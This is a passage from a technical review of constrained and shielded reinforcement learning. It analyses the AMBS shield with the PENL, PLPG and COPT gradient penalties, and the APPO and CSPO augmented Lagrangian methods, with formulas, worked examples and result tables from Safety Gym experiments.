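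The evaluation results warrant caution. The training curves come from five runs, but the final table comes from models trained with one seed and tested on ten others, so its spread does not measure how much training runs differ. The table lists the same four numbers for CPO and P3O on the Car circle task, which suggests a copying error. The tests also used deterministic actions. Sun and colleagues say this is why FCPO's return on the Point circle task was 96 in the final evaluation but only about 47 during training.

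FCPO's results were not very sensitive to its penalty weight, σ. With σ at 5, 10, 20 and 40, the ant's average return stayed between 3,145 and 3,192 and its cost between 21 and 24. Return changed most in the goal task for Point, where it fell from 20.8 to 18.9. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. Given the multiplier rule, the reason may be that the multiplier rarely reaches its upper bound, so changing the bound has little effect. If so, FCPO's steady training owes more to the learned multiplier and the quadratic term than to the exact penalty. A run without the upper bound would test this, but their experiments do not include one.

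## Gradient penalties for a shielded agent: PENL, PLPG and COPT

The penalties described so far affect how a policy learns, but they don't block dangerous actions while the agent is running. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and substitutes a safer one where necessary. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, found that a shield works poorly on Safety Gym unless the policy behind it also learns to avoid danger. They tested three gradient penalties for training the policy to do this, and claim more stable convergence for two of them, PLPG and COPT.

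### A shield that imagines the next steps

Shields come from formal verification. Classically, an engineer writes the safety requirement as a logical formula and supplies a model of every part of the environment that matters for safety. An algorithm then computes which actions are permissible in each state. This gives strong guarantees, but such a model seldom exists for a robot. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) let the agent learn the model instead. Their method, AMBS, needs only labels for whether the agent's current state is safe.

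AMBS builds on DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system with a world model. The world model is a neural network that compresses observations, such as camera images, into an internal state and predicts future states and rewards. DreamerV3 trains its policy entirely on sequences that the world model generates, called imagined traces, and uses the real environment only to collect data for the model.

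AMBS adds a cost prediction and a second policy. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy minimises cost. With the settings for Safety Gym, the shield goes through four steps before every action:

1. The task policy proposes an action, and the world model generates 512 traces that begin with it and continue under the task policy for 15 steps.
2. The shield adds up the predicted discounted cost of each trace, at 10 per unsafe step, and uses a cost critic to estimate what follows.
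3. It counts a trace as safe if the total is below 9.17, which is the cost of a single unsafe step at the end of a 30-step look-ahead.
4. If at least 99% of the traces are safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

At most five of the 512 traces may therefore be unsafe. The 99% threshold includes a margin for error, because the aim is to keep the true probability of safety above 90%.

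Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the shield's estimate is within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at least 1 − δ, if the number of traces m satisfies

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

and the world model is accurate enough. For their values of ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires 1,309 traces. The 512 they used would suffice only if the agent could sample from the real environment, where the requirement is a quarter as large. This shortfall matters little in practice, because near 99% the sampling error of 512 traces is only about 0.4 percentage points.

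The condition on the world model is much harder to meet. In every state, the KL divergence between the real and predicted next-state distributions must be at most ε²/(2n²), where n is the number of look-ahead steps. For 30 steps, the limit is 0.0000045. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption quite strong and suggest it may need to hold only in the states that matter for safety.

### Why an uninformed policy fights its shield

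In their example, a robot's shortest path to the goal crosses a hazard. The task policy proposes driving straight ahead. The shield predicts a violation and switches control to the backup policy, which brakes. Once the robot has stopped, the task policy proposes driving ahead again. Because the two policies keep taking control from each other, the robot never finds the safe path around the hazard.

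The task policy can't learn from this, because it trains on imagined traces that contain no shield. In those traces the robot crosses the hazard, reaches the goal and collects the reward. When Goodall and Belardinelli ran AMBS on Safety Gym without a penalty, returns varied widely, and they hypothesize that the conflict between the policies was the cause. According to their code repository, *AMBS*, the method needs a penalty on the task policy to work on Safety Gym.

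AMBS greatly reduced violations during training on Atari games without a gradient penalty. The 2023 version relied on the implicit assumption that the policy with the highest reward was also safe. In Seaquest, for example, the safety labels include death and running out of oxygen, which a good player avoids anyway. On Safety Gym, however, the fastest route is often unsafe.

The published settings suggest another reason for the conflict. The cost critic predicts the task policy's total discounted future cost, not just its cost over the next 30 steps. At a discount factor of 0.997, a policy that is unsafe in a fraction q of its steps has an expected cost of 10q/0.003. This exceeds the shield's threshold of 9.17 when q is above 0.00275, or about three unsafe steps per 1,000. Unless the code rescales the costs, a task policy with a much higher rate of unsafe steps triggers the shield in most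 states, even far from any hazard. The usual Safety Gym limit of 25 would allow about nine times this rate. The shield uses the lower of two critics' predictions, which makes it slightly less likely to intervene.

### PENL: a constant weight on cost

The simplest remedy, the penalty critic or PENL, changes the task policy's gradient to

E[ Σ_t (G_t − αG_t^C) ∇log π(a_t|s_t) ].

G_t and G_t^C are the reward and cost returns from step t onwards. Costs are positive here, so the minus sign discourages unsafe actions. Since α = 1 throughout, PENL applies a fixed penalty weight to imagined traces.

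The strength of the penalty depends on whether returns are normalised. The paper's settings include dividing returns by their spread, but the example commands in the repository turn normalisation off. Without normalisation, one unsafe step carries a penalty of 10 and reaching a goal earns 1, so a robot would have to reach ten more goals to make up for a single unsafe step. With normalisation, the penalty's weight depends on the current spread of rewards and costs, as in P3O.

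### The original probabilistic logic policy gradient

PLPG stands for probabilistic logic policy gradient, a method that Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, developed for agents with a given safety model. The model supplies P(safe|s,a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. From this and the base policy π, they construct a shielded policy:

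π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) P(safe|s,a) / P_π(safe|s),

where P_π(safe|s) is the average safety of the base policy's actions. Actions that are safer than average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

Suppose a car accelerates or brakes with equal probability. There is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating when there is one causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is safe with probability 0.28, and braking is always safe, so the base policy is safe with probability 0.64. The shielded policy accelerates with probability 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64, or about 0.22, which raises its probability of being safe to 0.84. It still accelerates sometimes, whereas earlier shields block unsafe actions completely, as *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

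Because some risk remains, PLPG combines two gradients. The first is an ordinary policy gradient, but for π⁺ instead of π. The second, weighted by α, increases log P_π⁺(safe|s). Yang, Marra and colleagues write the second term with a minus sign, which is correct for a loss to be minimized but not for an objective to be maximized.

They prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the base policy, according to the safety model. They also claim that PLPG converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in every state. Every action is then either completely safe or completely unsafe, so π⁺ takes only safe actions and the second gradient vanishes, leaving the standard policy gradient for the policy that controls the agent.

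A shield that only rejects unsafe actions lacks this property. The agent draws actions until one passes, and the learning algorithm updates the base policy as if it had chosen that action without the shield. The policy being updated therefore differs from the one that acts, and training may settle on a poor solution even with perfect safety information.

The claim about PLPG is still somewhat too strong for neural networks, because its proof relies on the policy gradient theorem. The theorem gives the right direction for each step but, as with IPO, does not ensure that training ends at the best policy.

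Yang, Marra and colleagues trained PLPG on two versions of each of three games, with five seeds and 600,000 steps. In two of the games the agent collects stars while avoiding fire, and in the third it drives a car that should stay off the grass. Normalised violations averaged 0.78 across the six versions for PPO without a shield, 0.58 for a rejection shield and 0.34 for PLPG, when both shields had perfect sensors. In the driving game, the rejection shield led to more violations than no shield. Its sensors detected nearby grass but did not account for the car's inertia.

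A larger safety weight did not reliably make the agent safer. With noisy sensors, raising α from 0.5 to 5 lowered the return in all six versions and increased violations in five of them. With perfect sensors, using both gradients gave an average violation score of 0.34, compared with 0.44 for the policy gradient alone and 0.52 for the safety gradient alone.

### PLPG for a learned shield

The original PLPG normally checks only the next step. Looking further ahead improved its results in Pacman, but the logic circuit that computes safety grew from 116 elements for one step to 373,676 for four, and a single evaluation took 27 seconds. Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the circuit with estimates from the backup policy's cost critic. They multiply the reward return by

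P(safe | s_t, a_t) / P(safe | s_t),

where both probabilities refer to the next 15 steps under the backup policy. An action from which the backup policy can't recover has a ratio near zero, so the reward it leads to no longer encourages it.

To compute the ratio, they treat the exponential of minus the expected cost as a probability of safety. With positive costs, the gradient becomes

E[ Σ_t (exp(−δ_t) G_t − αG_t^C) ∇log π(a_t|s_t) ],

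δ_t = c_t + V_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t),

where V_C is the backup policy's expected future cost. Training treats the exponential as a constant factor, and α is 0.8.

Their published formula has exp(δ_t), without the minus sign, because its derivation counts an unsafe step as −C. The penalty term requires the opposite convention, since subtracting a negative cost would reward violations. The formula therefore works as printed only if costs are negative in the first term and positive in the second. The pseudocode also mistakenly assigns the cost to safe states instead of unsafe ones.

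A bigger problem is that the exponential is a poor estimate of the probability. Without discounting, a backup policy with a 50% chance of avoiding a single unsafe step has an expected cost of 5, and the exponential turns this into a 0.7% chance of safety. For an action that removes the danger completely, the formula should multiply the return by 1/0.5 = 2, but it multiplies it by about 148. An error of 0.7 in the critic's prediction is enough to double or halve this factor. Rescaling the costs would reduce these effects.

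The adaptation also loses the argument for convergence. Writing the original gradient as an average over the base policy's actions gives

E_π[ (π⁺/π) G_t (∇log π − ∇log P_π(safe|s)) ].

Goodall and Belardinelli keep the ratio but drop the last gradient, and they calculate the ratio for the backup policy instead of the task policy. Their agent follows the task policy until the shield switches to the backup policy, rather than following π⁺. The original guarantee relied on the formula being the gradient of the reward that the running agent earns, which is no longer true after these changes. The agent also lacks perfect safety information, because its world model and critics are learned.

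### COPT: shrinking the return of unsafe traces

Counter-example guided policy optimisation, or COPT, borrows an idea from software verification, where a counter-example is a run of a program that breaks the specification. Here it is an imagined trace with an unsafe state. COPT computes the discounted cost x of the rest of the trace, starting from the current state, and passes it through a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

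W(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − γⁿ⁻¹C)/κ)).

The gradient is then

E[ Σ_t ((1 − W_t) G_t − αG_t^C) ∇log π(a_t|s_t) ].

Costs are positive in both terms, and training again treats the factor 1 − W_t as a constant. The published settings are C = 10, κ = 10, γ = 0.997, α = 1 and traces of 15 steps, which puts the middle of the curve at 0.997¹⁴ × 10 = 9.59. The table below shows how much of the return remains at the start of a trace if the unsafe steps come first.

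| Unsafe steps in the trace | Discounted cost | Share of return kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72% |
| 1 | 10 | 49% |
| 2 | 20 | 26% |
| 3 | 30 | 12% |
| 5 | 50 | 2% |
| 15 | 147 | almost 0 |

Under COPT, a trace with one unsafe step keeps about two thirds as much of its return as a clean one, although Goodall and Belardinelli describe the method as scaling the gradients of counter-examples to zero. A robot that briefly touches the edge of a hazard loses little of its return, while one that takes five steps to cross it loses nearly all. A steeper curve would make little difference, because the curve is centred on the cost of a single unsafe step. With κ = 1, clean traces keep 99.99% of their return and traces with one early violation still keep 40%.

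COPT also reduces the return of clean traces by 28%, so its penalty weight relative to that return is 1/0.72, or about 1.4, compared with 1 for PENL. Running PENL with α = 1.4 would help separate the effect of the curve from that of a stronger penalty.

Multiplying a return by a small factor discourages an action only if the return is positive. Goodall and Belardinelli allow G_t to be an advantage, which is negative for actions with below-average reward. Shrinking a negative advantage makes the policy update reduce the probability of an unsafe action by less. This applies to both COPT and PLPG, and in such cases only the cost term discourages the violation.

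### No cost limit in the gradients

In the two-action example, PLPG and COPT multiply the reward of action A by a factor f, while PENL leaves it unchanged (f = 1). The gradient is (f − α) p(1 − p) for all three methods, and none of their formulas includes the limit of 0.25. So p goes to 1 or to 0, as with any fixed penalty weight.

The shield has no cost limit either. It would reject action A every time, because A always leads to a violation, so the agent would play p = 0 and leave its budget of 0.25 unused. This fits the goal of Goodall and Belardinelli, who prefer the policy with the fewest violations over one with a higher reward. That preference corresponds to a cost limit of zero, or the lowest achievable value. Their methods are therefore not direct replacements for P3O or a Lagrangian method, which are meant to use an allowed amount of cost.

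### The Safety Gym experiment

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the three penalties on two goal tasks for the Point robot and one for the Car robot. In PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, only hazards count as unsafe, while PointGoal2 also includes collisions with vases and covers a larger area. The robots received camera images of 64 × 64 pixels as observations. Training lasted 1 million frames, or 1.5 million for PointGoal2, with five seeds per method.

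The baseline was DreamerV3 without a shield, trained with an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with a quadratic penalty on cost. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the limit on the discounted sum of costs was 1.0. With a discount factor of 0.997, this allows about three unsafe steps per 1,000, assuming one decision per frame. The strength of the penalty is hard to establish from the paper because the printed update rule probably contains a misprint. Under that rule, the coefficient that controls the quadratic penalty and the multiplier's updates starts at 0.000000005, jumps to 1 after one step and stays there.

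The next table gives the final return and total violations during training, with 95% confidence intervals. Goodall and Belardinelli published the same figures in their AAMAS extended abstract.

| Method | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: violations | PointGoal2: return | PointGoal2: violations | CarGoal1: return | CarGoal1: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PENL | 17.32 ± 3.29 | 9,354 ± 3,734 | 10.64 ± 2.61 | 29,720 ± 3,850 | 8.87 ± 2.95 | 11,423 ± 1,479 |
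| PLPG | 17.76 ± 2.18 | 13,937 ± 1,722 | 10.30 ± 3.44 | 30,673 ± 1,800 | 5.86 ± 2.30 | 13,236 ± 3,294 |
| COPT | 18.19 ± 1.72 | 10,766 ± 2,877 | 9.16 ± 4.07 | 30,839 ± 4,647 | 5.96 ± 4.15 | 14,500 ± 4,675 |
| DreamerV3 Lagrangian | 19.15 ± 0.92 | 24,996 ± 6,627 | 15.78 ± 1.84 | 52,157 ± 6,151 | 11.23 ± 4.10 | 28,639 ± 4,644 |

The shielded agents had far fewer violations than the baseline in every task. In PointGoal1 they reduced violations by 44 to 63% and still earned at least 90% of the baseline's return. They lost more return in the other tasks. In PointGoal2 they reduced violations by about 42% but earned only 58 to 67% of the baseline's return, although Goodall and Belardinelli believe that no method had converged there. In CarGoal1, where all methods were somewhat unstable, PLPG and COPT earned only about half as much reward as the baseline.

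These runs provide no evidence that the two more elaborate penalties are better than PENL. PENL had the lowest average number of violations in all three tasks and the highest return among the shielded methods in two of them, though the confidence intervals were wide throughout.

The comparison with the baseline doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the shield also reduces violations. Goodall and Belardinelli also ran DreamerV3 with no safety mechanism and AMBS with no penalty, but they did not test a gradient penalty on its own or add a shield to the Lagrangian baseline. The baseline's 24,996 violations in PointGoal1 average 25 per 1,000 frames over training, which equals the usual limit for a final policy.

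### Ten million frames

Goodall and Belardinelli extended training on PointGoal1 to 10 million frames because the shielded agents learned more slowly than the baseline. They base their claim of stable convergence on this experiment. They report that PENL appeared to diverge, while PLPG, COPT and the Lagrangian baseline remained more stable.

The last column below gives an estimated rate of violations after the first million frames. It is calculated by subtracting the totals of the shorter runs from those of the long runs, so it is reliable only if the long runs began in much the same way as the shorter ones.

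| Method | Final return | Violations | Later violations per 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| PENL | 16.60 ± 2.23 | 19,039 ± 2,339 | 1.1 |
| PLPG | 19.45 ± 1.62 | 17,049 ± 1,321 | 0.3 |
| COPT | 18.66 ± 2.15 | 18,320 ± 3,080 | 0.8 |
| DreamerV3 Lagrangian | 19.74 ± 1.43 | 46,153 ± 4,637 | 2.4 |

PENL's final return was 17.3 after 1 million frames and 16.6 after 10 million, a difference well within the noise. Meanwhile, PLPG improved from 17.8 to 19.5, and COPT from 18.2 to 18.7. PENL therefore failed to improve but did not collapse, so "diverge" is a strong word for what happened to its final return. These figures don't show whether its return fluctuated during training.

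The confidence intervals for the final return overlap for all four methods, but this doesn't rule out a real difference. A t-test on the published averages gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.08 for PENL against PLPG, and between 0.10 and 0.23 for PENL against COPT, depending on how Goodall and Belardinelli calculated their intervals. The evidence for an advantage over PENL is therefore suggestive for PLPG and weak for COPT. Both comparisons use five seeds in a single environment, the easiest of the three.

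The violation counts are consistent with this. Among the shielded methods, PLPG had the most violations after 1 million frames but the fewest after 10 million, and its estimated later rate is about a third of PENL's. However, the difference between the totals is small compared with their uncertainty. The baseline's later rate of 2.4 per 1,000 is below the three that its cost limit allows. More than half of its violations came in the first tenth of training, so its high total is mostly due to a slow start.

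Even if PENL is less stable, its gradient may not be the cause. The returns measure the performance of the whole agent, including the backup policy and the shield. A change in the critics or the world model could make the shield intervene more often and reduce the return, even if the task policy stayed the same. Plots of how often the shield intervened would help distinguish these explanations. Goodall and Belardinelli say that the convergence of PLPG and COPT needs more study, and leave open whether the two methods have any guarantees.

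### Later shields

Goodall and Belardinelli's later work, *RECREG* (2026), puts the guarantees into the shield instead of the gradient. It still trains a task policy and a backup policy. The AMBS shield predicts what happens if the task policy stays in control, whereas the RECREG shield predicts what happens if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy then takes over. It blocks the action only if the resulting risk is too high. A risky task policy can therefore keep control for as long as the backup policy could still keep the agent safe, which should make the conflict between the two policies less frequent.

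The risk allowed at each step is a share of the total allowed for the episode, so a total of 10% over 1,000 steps, for example, leaves 0.01% per step. For problems with a finite number of states, Goodall and Belardinelli prove safety and convergence results for both known environments and ones the agent has to learn. Their DreamerV3 version got good returns and had fewer violations than similar methods. Its safety guarantee depends on an accurately calibrated world model, so it has the same difficulty as AMBS's guarantee.

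*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) presents a companion method that uses Gaussian processes (statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction) instead of neural world models. The method computes the risk from a formula rather than from sampled traces, but the user must supply a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller is known to be safe. It had no violations on a set of control tasks that includes balancing a pole on a cart. Neither paper lists a convergence result for PLPG or COPT among its contributions.

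*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies probabilistic logic shields to options, which are behaviours that last for several steps.

*ProSh* (2025), by Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, presents a shield with an explicit cost limit. The agent gets a cost budget at the start of each episode, and its state includes the remaining budget. A learned cost critic estimates the cost of each action. The shield then mixes the policy's action probabilities with a backup action until the expected cost fits the budget. In the two-action example, if the policy always proposed A, the shielded agent would play A a quarter of the time, apart from a small safety margin. This is the best feasible policy, which PENL, PLPG and COPT cannot reach for any α.

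## Quadratic penalties combined with a multiplier: APPO and CSPO

P3O's penalty can hold the policy exactly at the cost limit because its slope jumps there, but the jump also makes training uneven. A penalty proportional to the square of the excess cost has no such jump, but on its own it leaves the policy over the limit. Augmented proximal policy optimization (APPO) and constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO) add a Lagrange multiplier to correct this. The quadratic term then mainly damps the oscillations that the multiplier causes.

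### Why a quadratic penalty misses the limit

A quadratic penalty has zero slope at the limit, so it cannot offset the reward's slope there. With the penalty (β/2) max(0, p − 0.25)², training in the two-action example settles at p = 0.25 + 1/β, which is 0.30 for β = 20. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* shows that, in general, the remaining violation is roughly the optimal multiplier divided by β.

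A larger β reduces the violation but makes the problem ill-conditioned. The objective then curves sharply in directions that change the cost and gently in all others, so steps small enough for the sharp directions make slow progress in the rest. In the two-action example, with a learning rate of 1 and the multiplier at its correct value, if β is above about 57, updates near the limit overshoot it and move away from it.

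### What the multiplier adds

The augmented Lagrangian combines both terms. Its weight on the cost gradient is

w = max(0, λ + β(J_C − d)).

In the classical method, the policy first adapts fully to this weight. The multiplier then takes the value that the weight has reached:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_C − d)).

Suppose λ starts at 0 and β is 20. The first solution is p = 0.30, as before. The excess is 0.05, so the multiplier becomes 20 × 0.05 = 1, its correct value. The next solution satisfies 1 + 20(p − 0.25) = 1, which gives p = 0.25. With β = 5, the first solution is worse, at p = 0.45, but the multiplier still becomes 1 and the second solution is still p = 0.25.

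One update is enough here because reward and cost are both linear in p. For nonlinear problems with equality constraints, the textbook chapter shows that the violation is roughly (λ* − λ)/β, where λ* is the optimal multiplier. Near the solution, each update reduces the error in λ to a fraction of its previous value, and that fraction is proportional to 1/β. Updating the multiplier can therefore bring the policy to the cost limit with a finite β, as long as β exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem.

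The agent without memory, which chooses A with the same probability in both steps of an episode, shows why there is a threshold. Its reward is p², its cost is p, and its multiplier at the limit of 0.25 is 0.5. The plain Lagrangian, p² − 0.5(p − 0.25), has its lowest value at p = 0.25, so gradient steps move the policy away from the solution. With the quadratic term, the objective near the limit is

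0.0625 + (1 − β/2)(p − 0.25)²,

and p = 0.25 becomes the best policy once β exceeds 2. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, describe this as a general advantage. Gradient methods on the plain Lagrangian cannot converge to some local solutions of non-convex problems, while the augmented version can converge to all that meet standard regularity conditions.

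### How the quadratic term damps oscillation

The augmented weight rises as soon as the cost does, even before the multiplier changes, so β damps the oscillation in the same way as the proportional gain K_P of a PID multiplier. If the multiplier has its own learning rate η, the two-action example follows the same equation as under PID control, with β in place of K_P. For η = 0.01, the oscillation disappears once β is above about 1.1.

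Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, already used a quadratic penalty in this way. The penalty adds β∇g∇gᵀ to their damping matrix at the solution, where g is the constraint function, without moving the solution. They tested it on a decoding problem with a linear objective, where a network had to recover a permutation matrix from a noisy signal. With multipliers alone, the system oscillated without damping. A penalty strength of 0.2 was enough for both 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 matrices, and any value from 0.02 to 2.0 worked.

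Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, for equality constraints, proportional-integral control and the augmented Lagrangian generate the same sequence of solutions when their settings and starting values match. For inequality constraints, such as a cost limit, they prove only that both methods are stable at the same solutions.

Their result requires a single gradient step between multiplier updates, whereas PPO takes many steps on each batch. During those steps, a PID multiplier stays fixed, while a quadratic penalty in the objective weakens as the estimated cost approaches the limit. When there are many steps between multiplier updates, they recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian, which APPO uses.

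### APPO's objective and update rule

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have APPO minimise

−L_R + (σ/2) [max(0, λ/σ + L_C)² − λ²/σ²].

L_R is PPO's clipped reward objective, L_C estimates the changed policy's excess cost, and σ corresponds to β. Differentiating gives a penalty weight of max(0, λ + σL_C). In the paper's practical version of this loss, the old policy's excess cost has a minus sign, which must be a misprint because the penalty would then weaken as the cost rose.

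The weight becomes positive when the cost is still λ/σ below the limit. Dai and colleagues say this margin lets the penalty build up before a violation. That is true compared with a quadratic penalty alone, but compared with a plain multiplier of the same size, APPO penalises cost less below the limit, because L_C is negative there. An overly cautious policy can therefore return to the limit sooner. This weaker penalty below the limit is as much a part of the damping as the stronger penalty above it.

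After the policy update, the multiplier follows the classical rule with σ as its step size. APPO also multiplies σ by a constant above 1 whenever its measure of violation exceeds 1/σ. By the paper's Proposition 1, the violation near the solution is about (λ* − λ)/σ, so σ grows while λ differs from λ* by more than about 1. The threshold 1/σ shrinks as σ grows, and once it is smaller than the noise in the cost estimates, noisy batches keep raising σ, which the algorithm never lowers.

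Dai and colleagues call the combined term an exact penalty. In Theorem 1, they state that for every σ above some finite value, the augmented problem has the same feasible optimal solutions as the constrained one. The theorem applies to the joint problem, in which the multiplier is also optimal. In the two-action example, no finite σ would be enough if λ were held at 0.

Belouadah and colleagues object that σ sets both the quadratic correction and how fast the multiplier grows, so the multiplier can grow too fast and cause new oscillations. The two-action example supports this objection. With one gradient step per multiplier update and a learning rate of 1, small swings shrink by almost half at each update when σ is 20, but grow when σ is 40.

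### The evidence that APPO is steadier

Dai and colleagues tested APPO on eight tasks, using two robots each for running under a speed limit, circling, reaching goals and pressing buttons. Among the methods whose average cost met the cost limit, APPO had the highest return in six tasks and tied with a plain primal-dual method in the car's goal task. In the humanoid's running task, its return of about 4,990 was 0.6 points lower than that of a PID Lagrangian method.

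The margins on the navigation tasks are less convincing. In the car's button task, APPO's return was 2.2 ± 2.4, compared with 1.8 ± 2.6 for the plain primal-dual method. APPO's average cost was 23.9 ± 52.3, which is below the limit of 25 but very uncertain.

The main evidence on oscillation is a set of training curves for the running ant. The plain method's multiplier lagged behind its cost, and both swung around the limit. A PID multiplier reduced the swings, and APPO settled closest to the limit. The plain method also oscillated at two other cost limits, while APPO converged to each of them. These comparisons agree with the theory, but Dai and colleagues call the ant's running task a toy task and don't report the size of the swings.

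Without the quadratic penalty (σ = 0), APPO becomes the plain primal-dual method, which was less stable. Removing the multiplier instead leaves a purely quadratic penalty, which controlled cost less precisely in the Point robot's goal task. In that task, APPO adapted to cost limits of 25 and 50 with settings tuned only for 50.

APPO's results are difficult to reproduce because, according to *SB-TRPO* (2025), its code is not publicly available. Belouadah and colleagues ran a version with σ = 0.2 and listed a separate multiplier learning rate of 0.035, although the original rule uses σ as both the penalty coefficient and the multiplier learning rate.

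### Quadratic terms for single states and actions

The damping is less reliable when the multiplier is a neural network that assigns a different penalty to every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that APPO's approach then reduced oscillation only to a limited extent and often lowered task performance. They explain that a network that raises the penalty in a dangerous state also raises it in similar but safe states, and that as the policy changes, the network can forget penalties that are still necessary. Their method keeps the quadratic term but trains the network by regression towards the value the classical multiplier rule gives for each state.

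In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply the quadratic term to single actions. Their policy is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it into an action in several steps. The Lagrangian guides these steps, so any irregularity in it disturbs the choice of action as well as training. For a wheeled robot, the augmented Lagrangian had a visibly smoother surface than the standard one after 100 episodes.

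They also claim that the quadratic term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but this does not follow when the limit binds. The plain and augmented values of an action then agree only if its predicted cost is exactly at the limit. In the two-action example, A's cost is 0.75 over the limit and B's is 0.25 under it. At the correct multiplier, the plain Lagrangian gives both actions the same value, but the augmented one gives B a higher value. A quadratic penalty on each action is therefore stricter than one on the average cost.

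### CSPO and the shortest step back to the limit

APPO's correction depends on how far the policy is over the limit, but not on how strongly the cost responds to a change in its parameters. Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO to take both into account. Let g be the excess cost and ∇g its gradient. The smallest parameter change s that returns a policy to the limit solves

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to g + ∇gᵀs = 0,

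where the constraint is a straight-line approximation of the cost. Any part of s perpendicular to ∇g would lengthen the step without affecting this estimate, so s must equal −ν∇g for some number ν. Substituting this into the constraint gives ν = g/‖∇g‖², and therefore

s = −(g/‖∇g‖²) ∇g.

The step length is g/‖∇g‖, so for the same excess, the step is shorter where the cost is steeper. In the two-action example at p = 0.30, the excess is 0.05 and the gradient is 0.21, so the step lowers θ by 0.238 and brings p to 0.2525. The remaining excess of 0.0025 is the error of the linear approximation.

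Because a full step is risky with noisy estimates, CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the excess. It also keeps reward in the objective and adds the correction as a quadratic penalty:

(α/2) w max(0, g)², with w = 1/‖∇g‖².

A Lagrange multiplier with its own learning rate completes the method. The total weight on the cost gradient, the effective multiplier, is

λ + αw max(0, g).

CSPO calculates w once per batch, using one extra gradient evaluation, and then holds it constant. To limit the effect of noise, it clips w to a fixed range and averages it over successive updates. The pseudocode for w omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) that appears in the cost estimate. With γ = 0.99, this makes the unclipped weight 10,000 times larger, so the clipping range may affect w as much as the measured steepness does.

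Dividing by ‖∇g‖² makes the correction independent of the units of cost. Multiplying all costs by ten makes g and ∇g ten times larger and w a hundred times smaller, so the correction stays the same. But multiplying all rewards by ten makes the correction relatively weaker.

The correction limits violations while the multiplier is still too small. In the two-action example with λ = 0, the policy would settle at p = 0.30 for α = 0.85 and at about 0.45 for α = 0.3, instead of moving towards 1. λ still has to rise to 1, which takes the same net excess of 1/η as with a plain multiplier, but CSPO spreads that excess over a longer period of milder violations.

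Unlike APPO's quadratic term, CSPO's correction is zero when the cost is below the limit, so it damps only the part of each oscillation above the limit. In the example with η = 0.01, that is enough to end the oscillation. Once the cost has risen above the limit, it falls back slowly without undershooting.

### What the propositions guarantee

Proposition 3.2 states that adding the quadratic term does not change the problem's KKT points, the candidates for a constrained optimum. It assumes that the estimates of reward and cost are continuously differentiable and that both versions of the problem satisfy the same regularity condition. The proof uses the fact that the added term and its gradient are zero at every feasible policy, so it also works for any other smooth penalty with this property. The proposition shows that the quadratic term preserves the solutions of each update's surrogate problem,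 but not that training finds them.

Proposition 4.2 concerns a single gradient step from a policy over the limit. Suppose ∇g changes smoothly and the lengths of the reward and cost gradients are at most G_R and G_g nearby. A small enough step then reduces the excess whenever

g > G_R G_g / (αw‖∇g‖²).

The policy changes little within one batch, so w‖∇g‖² stays close to 1 and the threshold is about G_R G_g/α. The proof leaves out the multiplier, but including it could only lower the cost further.

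In the two-action example with λ = 0, the proposition guarantees a decrease for p above 0.30 if α = 0.85, and above about 0.45 if α = 0.3. The policy would settle at exactly these values, so the quadratic term alone is guaranteed to remove only part of the violation, and the multiplier has to remove the rest. The proposition also assumes exact gradients and plain gradient steps, whereas training uses sampled, clipped estimates.

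### How quickly CSPO recovers

Belouadah and colleagues measured recovery on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. Violation frequency is the share of epochs after the first 30% of training in which the average cost exceeds the limit. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost returns to within the limit. Reward preservation is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it.

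The table shows the average time to safety, with the number of violations in brackets. The bracketed numbers appear to count epochs in violation, since 123 separate violations of five epochs each would not fit into a run of 500 epochs.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 3.1 (66) | 4.1 (116) | 7.1 (112) | 6.5 (144) |
| Point Button | 3.7 (104) | 5.2 (145) | 5.1 (83) | 5.0 (125) |
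| Car Goal | 4.2 (117) | 4.4 (135) | 7.2 (141) | 6.1 (148) |
| Car Button | 4.5 (116) | 5.0 (142) | 11.8 (214) | 12.3 (108) |
| Ant | 5.2 (123) | 4.6 (139) | 14.0 (122) | 8.9 (135) |
| Humanoid | 4.9 (101) | 4.2 (135) | 9.7 (140) | 6.5 (124) |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 (40) | 3.2 (84) | 26.3 (110) | 9.3 (118) |
| Hopper | 2.3 (13) | 3.0 (129) | 20.7 (83) | 9.5 (114) |
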